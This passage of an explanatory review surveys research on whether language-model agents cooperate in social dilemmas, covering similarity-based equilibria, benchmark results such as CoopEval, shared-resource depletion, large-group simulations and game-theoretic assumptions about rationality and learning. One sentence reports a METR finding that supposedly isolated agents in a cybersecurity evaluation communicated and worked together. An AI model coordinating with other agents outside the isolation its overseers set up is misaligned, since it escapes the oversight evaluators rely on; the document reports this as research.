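The threat of retaliation in an open-ended game can also explain why agents cooperate after a shared history. Retaliation is a less likely explanation when agents see records of each other's play against scripted characters, because they have had no chance to reward or punish each other. But these records still show whether a partner tends to cooperate, so an agent might be responding to a good reputation rather than to likeness. A useful test would pair two agents with matching but uncooperative records, who would have some reason to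 cooperate if likeness matters but none if only reputation does.

### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu and colleagues give each agent a number for similarity, b, instead of asking it to infer similarity, and they define an equilibrium that depends on b. Suppose all players use the same strategy and one considers switching. That player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no such switch would increase the player's payoff. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. When b is 1, a strategy qualifies only if players couldn't do better by all using a different one.

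With payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1, the threshold follows from two comparisons. If both players defect, a player who switches to cooperating expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1, compared with 0 for continuing to defect, and so gains if b is above 1/2. If both cooperate, a player who switches to defecting expects b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2 = 2 − 2b, compared with 1 for continuing to cooperate, and so gains if b is below 1/2. Cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium above 1/2, and defection is the only one below it. At exactly 1/2, any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium.

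Grim trigger required a γ of at least 1/2 for much the same reason, since a partner's cooperation is worth twice what cooperating costs. If the benefit is larger relative to the cost, less similarity is enough. In another game Kundu and colleagues used, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 5, so the similarity threshold is 1/5.

The embedded agent's 75% threshold in the table and the threshold of 1/2 in the b-similarity equilibrium measure different things. In the table, a partner that doesn't act like the agent does the opposite, whereas in the b-similarity equilibrium, a partner that doesn't switch keeps to its original move, whichever that was. Calling another agent "70% similar" is therefore ambiguous, and cooperating is the better choice only if the figure is meant in the b-similarity sense.

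### Nine language models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, varying X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They defined this as similarity in how the two reason about the same strategic problem. They also told the models that each agent was independently maximising its own points and that the other agent had the same information. Models had interpreted an earlier wording, "you are X% similar to your opponent", in at least three ways when it was given without explanation.

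The models played a single prisoner's dilemma with each payoff 1 higher than the payoffs used here. Each result averages ten answers, and the models used low reasoning effort where the researchers could set it. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Response as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from full defection at 0% to full cooperation, which it reaches at a score between 60% and 80% |
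| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score, with cooperation rising slowly |

Some of the models' written reasoning closely repeats the philosophers' dispute. In one answer at a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, which are the values in the 80% row of the table above plus 1. In another answer at the same score, it argued that two rational players facing the same payoffs would both see that defecting is dominant. It gave that argument again at 100%. This may explain why its cooperation collapsed, because stronger evidence that a partner reasons as the model does is also stronger evidence that the partner will find the argument for defecting.

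Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons given in these texts. Maximising one's own payoff was important for all the models at every score, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. As scores rose, the models appealed more often to the idea that players in the same position will reach the same decision, and did so in up to 96% of cases. If the texts reflect how the models decided, the models cooperated out of self-interest.

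Results with different payoffs also support the equilibrium as a description of the models' behaviour. When a higher benefit of cooperation lowered the threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time from scores of 10–30% upwards. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, made no qualitative difference. In the original game, Gemini with high reasoning effort switched sharply to cooperation at about 50%.

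The description fits less well in larger groups. In a three-player game, each player could contribute one unit, and the researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players. The similarity threshold is again 1/2, but Gemma and DeepSeek never contributed more than 42% of the time and Claude never contributed at all. Kundu and colleagues point out that with a similarity of 50% to each of two partners, the chance that both cooperate is only 25%. The models may have reasoned this way, but it is a mistake in this game, because a player's expected payoff depends on the average number of contributors and not on whether everyone contributes.

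The wording of the prompt also affected the models' choices. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. A model that calculated expected payoffs would have made the same choice under both wordings.

These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may well respond differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to have more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. They also cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected a partner to reason as they did, not on whether they were the same model.

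### Scores made of random noise

A similarity score gives a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the partner will do. Kundu and colleagues examined whether models check this by telling them which test the score supposedly came from. The tests included moral dilemmas, personality questions, expert-level exam questions and problems in decision theory. In two control conditions, an outside process had tossed a coin or rolled a die repeatedly for each agent, and the score showed how often the two agents' results matched. The prompt told the models to think hard about how much the test mattered.

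The source of the score made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random sequences as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%, DeepSeek about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude cooperated about as much with random scores as with others. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

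This counts heavily against the idea that these models cooperate because they recognise a similar reasoner. Matching coin tosses are no evidence of what a partner will decide, so an evidential decision theorist would ignore them. A model that cooperates on seeing a high score could take its own response as evidence that its partner will do the same, but only if it already thought its partner was like itself, and the coin tosses gave it no reason to think so. For Gemini and Claude, the word "similar" next to a high number seems to explain much of the cooperation.

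### Models that overrate their likeness

Kundu and colleagues next calculated real similarity scores for five of the models, using two methods. The first usually counted how often two models gave the same answer to 150 questions. In the second, each model read another's answers and explanations, but not its own answers, and judged how similar the two models were. The models then played one another, seeing only the resulting score. The table gives average payoffs on the scale used here, where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0.

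| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam questions | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Decision-theory problems | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Personality questions | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.73 |

How well similarity scores work, compared with other ways of getting models to cooperate, depends heavily on what the scores are based on. Scores based on agreement about moral dilemmas or personality questions did slightly better than mediation, while those based on agreement about exam questions produced almost no cooperation. The best version, which earned 0.80, did about as well as contracts. In that version, models judged one another from their explanations on the personality questions, without seeing the answers. But the scores are doubtful. The models judged themselves at least 62% similar to one another on every test, including the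 exam questions, where their answers seldom agreed. The scores depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged. They dropped when the judge saw only the other model's answers without the explanations, so models may mistake fluent reasoning in a familiar style for similarity.

Two models that disagree on exam questions may still make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so their moves in the game are better evidence of whether they choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, while Gemini cooperated at high ones, yet these two models also received high scores when compared with each other. If a Gemini agent cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of such a score, it gets −1 and GPT-5.4 mini gets 2. The average payoffs don't show this loss, because in this game they equal the proportion of moves that are cooperative.

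Agreement rates can also mislead, because two agents that answer the two-option moral questions at random agree about half the time. An agreement rate of 75% is therefore only halfway from chance to a perfect match. Kundu and colleagues included the figure for random answers in their prompts, but a model that treated 60% agreement as b = 0.6 would cooperate on far too little evidence.

Similarity may affect cooperation even when nobody mentions it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, among 276 pairs of language models playing eight games, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated significantly more. This held after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as differences in performance. But similar models could cooperate because they share habits or understand each other's messages more easily, without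 recognising that they are alike.

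## Do language-model agents cooperate when no rule is given?

Nearly every language model that Kundu and colleagues tested defected in a single round when the prompt didn't mention similarity. These models had finished training before the games began, so playing could not change their weights. Interaction can still matter, because a model sees the history of play in its prompt and because people may stop using models that earn little. Anything else a model brings to a game comes from its training, which included much human writing about fairness, trust and the prisoner's dilemma.

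### Six models in four social dilemmas

For the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play one another in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels.

The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, the trust game, and the three-player contribution game (a public goods game) that Kundu and colleagues also used. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

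The models played each game once with nothing added, and then with one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** after each round, the same players meet again with probability 0.8. They see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see those partners' recent records. A fuller version adds the records of the partners' earlier partners, and so on.
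- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan they all know and whose moves can depend on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts:** players may agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make anyone who defects pay the other player 1.5. A player then earns more by cooperating whatever the other does, getting 1 instead of 0.5 if the other cooperates and 0.5 instead of 0 if the other defects. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 1 and refusing earns at most 0.

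Contracts and mediators are explicit rules. The players can read the terms, and something outside the game enforces them. The models write these rules themselves, though. Each proposes a contract or mediator, and they vote on which to use. Repeating the game adds no rule or enforcer. Reputation requires somebody to keep and share records, but no rule sets how players must treat someone with a bad record.

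The scores below run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the score after selection for higher payoffs. The researchers could not calculate this score for reputation.

| Mechanism | Explicit rule? | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | No | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | No | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | No | 0.321 | – |
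| Reputation, fuller record | No | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | Yes | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Yes | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With nothing added, only the older GPT-4o cooperated at all often. Reasoning made no difference, since Gemini 3 Flash defected with and without it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't explain why the scores differ so much. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract shows the new payoffs directly, whereas a model has to interpret a record of past games. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. Reputation might have done better if the agents could have agreed on how to judge one another's records.

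With repetition, the models' scores varied widely around the average. On the same scale, they scored 0.89 in the trust game, 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. A player in a group of three can't punish one defector without also hurting the other cooperator, which may partly explain the low score for public goods. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or appears so often in their training text.

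The reputation results suggest that the models were not calculating what was in their interest. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.54 as the chance of further rounds fell from 0.9 to 0.7, even though a lower chance should make cooperation less attractive. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet.

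### What selection changes

To simulate selection, the researchers started with a population split equally among the models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more than average gained a larger share, but no model changed how it played.

When nothing was added to the games, selection removed GPT-4o and left a population of defectors. When the games were repeated, selection favored cooperators instead, even in the public goods game, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. In that game, the Gemini models and Claude did well against the final population, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen earned much less. One model that keeps defecting can ruin cooperation for its whole group, so the others do far better as such models become rare.

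This is the best evidence in CoopEval for cooperation without symbolic rules, because the models could base their choices only on their shared history. But selection was limited to six existing models, so it could not produce a new strategy designed to exploit the survivors, as the training methods of Meulemans and colleagues can.

### Why 25 models gave a different picture

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports far more variation. The 25 models played 38 games. In ten of these, mostly versions of the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved much more alike in games that tested coordination.

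The two studies put their models in quite different situations:

| | CoopEval with nothing added | Affonso's cooperation games |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One round | Usually ten rounds, with the number announced |
| History shown | None | All earlier rounds |
| Goal in the prompt | Maximise own points | None in the example prompt |
| Opponents | The six models | Fixed strategies and, for 16 of the 25 models, other models |

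Cooperation could therefore earn more than defection in Affonso's games. The main prisoner's dilemma gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who exploited a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. CoopEval's score of 0.587 for repetition is the fair comparison, rather than 0.072.

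The choice of opponents also exaggerates the gap between models. Claude Opus 4.6 met only fixed strategies, once each, and its partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds. GPT-5 Nano also met other models, and its partners had cooperated in only 31%. If Opus had responded the same way to partners that cooperated 31% of the time, it would have cooperated in about 32% of rounds. That estimate is probably too low, since some of GPT-5 Nano's partners defected only in response to its own defections. A large gap would still remain, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated just 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

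Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Affonso's games it cooperated in every opening round and in 32% of final rounds, when cooperating could no longer bring future benefit. In CoopEval's single-round games it nearly always defected. CoopEval's instruction to maximise points may explain the difference, or the model may have kept returning its partner's cooperation out of habit in Affonso's final rounds. Running the single-round games without that instruction would help separate these explanations.

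Other models behaved very differently in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, when Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round back to the first.

### Does more reasoning reduce cooperation?

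Two 2025 studies that Tewolde reviews link reasoning to selfish play. Li and Shirado observed that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games, taking a share of the pot without contributing.

Comparisons between closely related models give a weaker result. The next table shows the cooperation rates that Affonso measured.

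| Models compared | Standard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

In CoopEval's repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.627 with reasoning and 0.650 without, a difference well within the margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even standard models on text from reasoning models. If so, standard models may have learned to act like reasoning models, and switching reasoning off would no longer restore the older, more cooperative behaviour.

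Less cooperation may show greater rationality when a model is instructed to maximise its own points in a single round. Defecting is then the dominant move, so a model that reasons its way to defecting has made no mistake.

Repeated games are different, as the totals of 14 and 32 against tit-for-tat show. At first a model has no evidence that its partner will reciprocate, but it can test this by cooperating once, which loses few points at most. GPT-5 Nano rarely did so, and it rarely reciprocated when partners cooperated. It seems to have applied the single-round argument to a longer game. Backward induction would justify constant defection if each player expected the other to follow the same argument, but a partner's continued cooperation is evidence that the partner isn't following it.

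Gemini 3 Pro's play is closer to what a self-interested player would choose against a partner that reciprocates. It cooperated in more than half of the rounds while its partner could still retaliate, and stopped once its partner no longer could. Careful reasoning can therefore favour cooperation for most of a game, and free-riding in a repeated game may reflect too narrow a view of the game. Whether the free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found was a mistake depends on whether contributing would have led the other players to contribute more.

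### A shared energy reserve

Cooperation can fail even when it would serve each agent's long-term interest. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model each manage a household that generated electricity by day and used it at night. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each household needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day more than it generated, or 11 kWh for all four, and could draw the shortfall from a shared reserve. The reserve replenished itself daily, fastest when it was half full.

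Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own household supplied and a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that the game would last 24 rounds.

The researchers changed only how fast the reserve renewed, then measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it renewed fastest.

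| Fastest daily renewal | Total need | Average shortfall, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0–0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13.2–35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39.4–57.6% |

The first two rows are weak evidence about cooperation, because the households could take all they needed without draining the reserve. In the last row, each household would have needed to save less than half a kWh a day, under 5% of its night-time use, to keep withdrawals in line with the fastest renewal. The households emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs and then had to rely on the public grid, which the agents had instructions to avoid.

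Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, though they would drain it at 0.90 when renewal was too slow to meet demand. The calculation is approximate because it covered only policies that stay the same from round to round, but it suggests that the models behaved like households that give too little weight to the future. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% in the hardest condition, but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

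The models didn't restrain themselves, even though their training text almost certainly included the "tragedy of the commons" and the prompt described the danger. Interaction was unlikely to help, because an agent that saw the reserve fall couldn't tell who was responsible and so couldn't reward restraint or punish excess.

### Groups of up to 256 agents

Having a language model choose every move becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They prompted each model for either a collective attitude, using words such as "prosocial", or a selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs per attitude for each of three games. The programs played in anonymous groups of up to 256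 for 20 rounds, given only the number of others who had cooperated in each earlier round.

The models interpreted the same instruction differently. Over all possible histories in a four-player public goods game, the collective programs written by Claude and GPT cooperated about two thirds of the time, while Gemini's cooperated only 39% of the time. But Gemini's selfish programs were mild enough that groups made up only of them still did fairly well. Groups of Claude's or GPT's programs did much worse once the share of collective programs fell to around 40%.

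The researchers then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude. Users compared payoffs with a random peer and were more likely to copy a peer who had earned more. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
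|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some groups of four happen to contain only collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. A group of 64 almost never contains only collective users.

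The payoffs also changed with group size. In the public goods game, the group shares twice what its members contribute. A contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The collapse in large groups may therefore be due as much to this weaker incentive as to the number of agents.

In CoopEval's repeated public goods game, a contributor also gets back 0.5 of each unit, yet selection raised the score to 0.99. CoopEval's players could see what each individual did, whereas Willis and colleagues' programs received only totals. The programs also couldn't adapt in ways their authors hadn't foreseen. Either difference might explain why selection was less favourable to cooperation in the anonymous groups.

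Each of these programs is an explicit rule, but a language model wrote it and no designer specified its contents. The programs were complete before play began, so the tendency to cooperate came from the prompt and from how the model interpreted words like "prosocial". Interaction affected which programs users kept, and in large groups they dropped most of the collective ones.

Outside such games, agents have also coordinated without being asked. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a real cybersecurity evaluation had communicated and worked together. They may have shared the same aim, in which case they coordinated but did not resolve a social dilemma.

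### Interaction or inherited human norms?

A model that cooperates in a familiar game may be repeating what people have written about that game. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to limit this by hiding the payoffs, so that agents harvesting a shared resource have to learn from experience how much their effort yields. Each agent also sees how some of the others are doing and can give up some of its own payoff to punish them. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm in plain language, the group votes, and all the agents receive the winning norm.

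Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation with different language models, though some models sustain it better than others. Hiding the payoffs makes it harder for a model to recall the solution to a textbook game, but the model can still draw on human ideas about fair shares when it proposes a norm. The winning norm is an explicit rule, even though the group chose it, so the cooperation that follows still involves a symbolic rule.

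A model's first move is better evidence of its existing tendencies than its later moves, because its partner hasn't done anything yet. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of every one of Affonso's games. Interaction within the game explains much of its later behavior, since it usually stopped cooperating after a partner defected.

Human text can't be the whole explanation either, because models trained on much of the same writing cooperate at very different rates, even within one company. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to the further training that models receive after learning from text, but the data don't show which part of that training matters.

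Models may also learn defection from human writing, since textbooks explain at length why it is the dominant move. In Affonso's sample of the models' written reasoning, GPT-5 Nano used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus 4.6, and Opus used "fairness" more than twenty times as often as GPT-5 Nano. Both models may be repeating arguments that are familiar from human writing.

Changing a game so that the textbook answer is wrong is one way to tell recall from reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues' stag hunt comes close to such a test because hunting together is an equilibrium, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often failed to choose it. They may have carried over defection from other games or avoided the risk of hunting alone.

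## What do these results assume about rationality?

An agent that does not hunt the stag may still be rational. If it believes its partner probably won't join the hunt, hunting the stag is the worse choice, and any mistake is in its beliefs, not in how it acts on them. So far, "rational" has meant only that an agent maximises its own expected reward. Game theorists usually mean more than this, and different results on cooperation rely on different parts of that broader meaning.

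### What the word can include

At least six assumptions go by the name of rationality, and an agent can meet some of them without the others.

- The agent maximises its own reward. An agent that also gives weight to its partner's reward fails this condition, however well it reasons.
- It responds to incentives, which means that it shifts towards whatever pays more. A naive learner does this even when it is still far from its best response. Extortion needs nothing more from its victim.
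- Its beliefs can become accurate. An agent that is certain from the start that its partner flips a coin will never discover that the partner plays tit-for-tat.
- It plans optimally. Against grim trigger, an agent that considers only the current round defects, because 2 is more than 1. An agent that considers two rounds cooperates and then defects, for a total of 3 instead of 2.
- It sees the same game as its partner, with the same moves, payoffs and length.
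- Rationality is common knowledge. Each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Game theorists often assume, without saying so, that all players see the same game. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, drops this assumption and gives each player a private version of the game. Suppose A wrongly believes that an operator fines any defector 2, while B knows that there is no fine. In A's version, if B cooperates, A earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A earns −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. A therefore cooperates, B defects, and they get −1 and 2 respectively. Trencsenyi calls this outcome a weak hypergame Nash equilibrium because each player made an equilibrium move in the game it thought it was playing.

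Trencsenyi's software takes an outcome, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and searches for private versions of the game that would make that outcome rational. This helps explain odd behaviour after the fact, but almost any move can count as rational if there are few enough limits on what players may believe. Calling an agent rational then means little unless someone measures its beliefs separately.

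### From $5 down to $2

A player needs no view of how the other player thinks to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but does need one in the traveller's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues included in CoopEval. The table gives a seller's payoff for each pair of prices.

| Own price | Other names $2 | Other names $3 | Other names $4 | Other names $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
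| $3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| $4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| $5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

A seller that maximises its payoff never names $5. Naming $4 earns more on average than naming $5 if the other seller might name $4 or $5, and naming $2 does if not.

Ruling out $4 requires a further assumption, because $4 is the best reply to $5. A seller gives up $4 only if it is confident that the other won't name $5, which requires believing that the other is rational too. To rule out $3 in the same way, the seller must be confident that the other won't name $4, so it must also believe that the other believes the seller is rational. That leaves $2, and both sellers get 2 when they could have had 5 each by naming $5. If prices ran from $2 to $100, the argument would need 98 eliminations, and almost every one would add a level of belief about belief.

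Doubt about the other seller's reasoning can change the best price. Suppose the other seller names $5 with probability p and $2 otherwise. Naming $2 earns 2 + 2p dollars on average and naming $4 earns 6p, so naming $4 is better if p is above 1/2. In CoopEval's single-round games, GPT-4o played the cooperative move about half the time. If it named $2 the rest of the time, a partner would have earned about as much by naming $4 as by naming $2.

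The newer models nearly always defected in these games. This is consistent with the full chain of reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the models followed it, because $2 is also the textbook answer.

The trust game needs a shorter chain of reasoning. The player who decides whether to share earns more by keeping the money, whatever the investor does. The investor has no dominant move. Investing earns it 10 if its partner shares and 0 if not, while holding back earns it 6 if its partner shares and 4 if not. Investing is therefore better if the partner is more than 50% likely to share, so an investor that holds back needs some reason to think its partner is selfish.

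### A game of exactly 100 rounds

Backward induction, the argument for defecting throughout a game of known length, has the same structure. Defecting in round 100 requires no belief about how the partner reasons. To defect in round 99, the player must expect its partner to defect in round 100 whatever happens, so it must believe that the partner is rational. To defect in round 98, it must also believe that the partner believes the player is rational. Defecting in round 1 requires 99 levels of such beliefs. If rationality is common knowledge, the players hold all of these beliefs, so both defect from the start and end with 0 each instead of 100.

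A slight doubt is enough to undo this. Suppose a player thinks that its partner uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If the player always defects, its expected payoff is 2p. If it instead cooperates until the partner defects, and defects in round 100 in any case, it earns 99 + 2 = 101 against grim trigger and −1 against a constant defector, or 102p − 1 on average. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 1/100. Common knowledge of rationality requires p to be exactly zero, which is a strong assumption for any real pair of agents.

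Tewolde and colleagues say that not knowing when the game ends is crucial for rational cooperation, so CoopEval's repeated games have no fixed end. Weis and colleagues instead trained their agents on games of exactly 100 rounds, which they consider a good enough approximation of an endless game for networks as small as theirs. The networks receive moves and rewards but no round number, so they would have to count to 100 to recognise the last round.

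The result therefore depends partly on the agents' limits. If a network could count rounds, training would lead it to defect in round 100, because the other player would have no later round in which to retaliate. Once both learners defected in round 100, the same would be true of round 99, and further training could spread defection to earlier rounds. Neither learner would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, because each stage of training would replace one step of the backward induction argument. The fixed strategies in the pool might slow this down, since they don't change their behaviour near the end. Adding the round number to the networks' input would show how much of the cooperation depends on the lack of that information.

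The tit-for-tat network of Aghajohari and colleagues had a similar limit. Its games lasted six rounds, but its only input was the outcome of the previous round, so it could not identify the last one. In Affonso's games, where the prompt announced the number of rounds, Gemini 3 Pro took only the first step of backward induction and defected in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did not take even that step. Experiments like these can show that limited agents cooperate, but not that agents with common knowledge of rationality would, because such agents defect in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

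### Learning instead of common knowledge

Players may be able to learn how others behave instead of knowing it in advance. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) models players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs and hold private beliefs about one another's strategies. They don't need to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Each plays a best response to its beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule.

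The main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually predict the future of the game accurately and play something close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A small grain of truth is enough because each observation multiplies the odds. Suppose a player gives grim trigger a probability of 1% and gives the other 99% to a partner that flips a coin in every round. As long as the player cooperates, each cooperative move by the partner doubles the odds of grim trigger. After seven such moves the odds are 128 to 99, and after ten they are 1,024 to 99, a probability of 91%. If the player had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero whatever the partner did. In general, the total prediction error has an upper limit proportional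 to log(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the truth, so the limit for a prior of one in a million is only twice the limit for one in a thousand.

The theorem does not favour cooperation, though. For example, two players with γ = 0.9 might each believe that the other uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Cooperating first, and continuing as long as the partner does too, is worth 10p − (1 − p), while defecting is worth 2p. Both players therefore cooperate if p is above 1/9 and defect if it is below. In either case, their beliefs contain a grain of truth and they are in equilibrium from the first round.

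Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the same point about much more sophisticated learners. Two of them won't necessarily cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Why the grain of truth is hard to guarantee

In that example, whatever a player believed, its best reply was one of the two strategies the players already thought possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a larger set of strategies with the same property. Each one cooperates until a fixed round or until the partner defects, and then defects forever.

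Adding tit-for-tat means the set no longer contains every best reply. A player that has defected may now want to offer cooperation again, in case its partner plays tit-for-tat and will return it. No strategy in the set does this, so a player may end up doing something its partner had ruled out. Theorists can add the new strategy, but that changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best replies, which may again fall outside the set. Meulemans and colleagues describe this circularity as the core of the problem. The solution has to be a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the set itself.

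Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) proved that the difficulty arises in many infinitely repeated games. If players in these games hold sufficiently diverse beliefs and optimise, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not play. His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) generalises this result, showing that for a large class of games no beliefs satisfy three conditions together. Roughly, players must be able to learn to predict each other, they must have a good reply among the strategies they consider possible, and those strategies must include simple variants of each one, such as the same strategy with the moves relabelled.

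These theorems have limits. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state Nachbar's result for games in which no player has a dominant move in a single round. In that form, it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, which has a dominant move. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar asks for too much, because for play to approach an equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy they consider possible. Norman shows that this weaker condition can be met in many of the games the theorem covers, including coordination games.

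Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001, which is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected payoff. Foster and Young added a small random amount to each payoff, so an exact tie has probability zero and rational players don't randomise. But if a player's moves aren't random, an opponent that can predict them will exploit them. The players must therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

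### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

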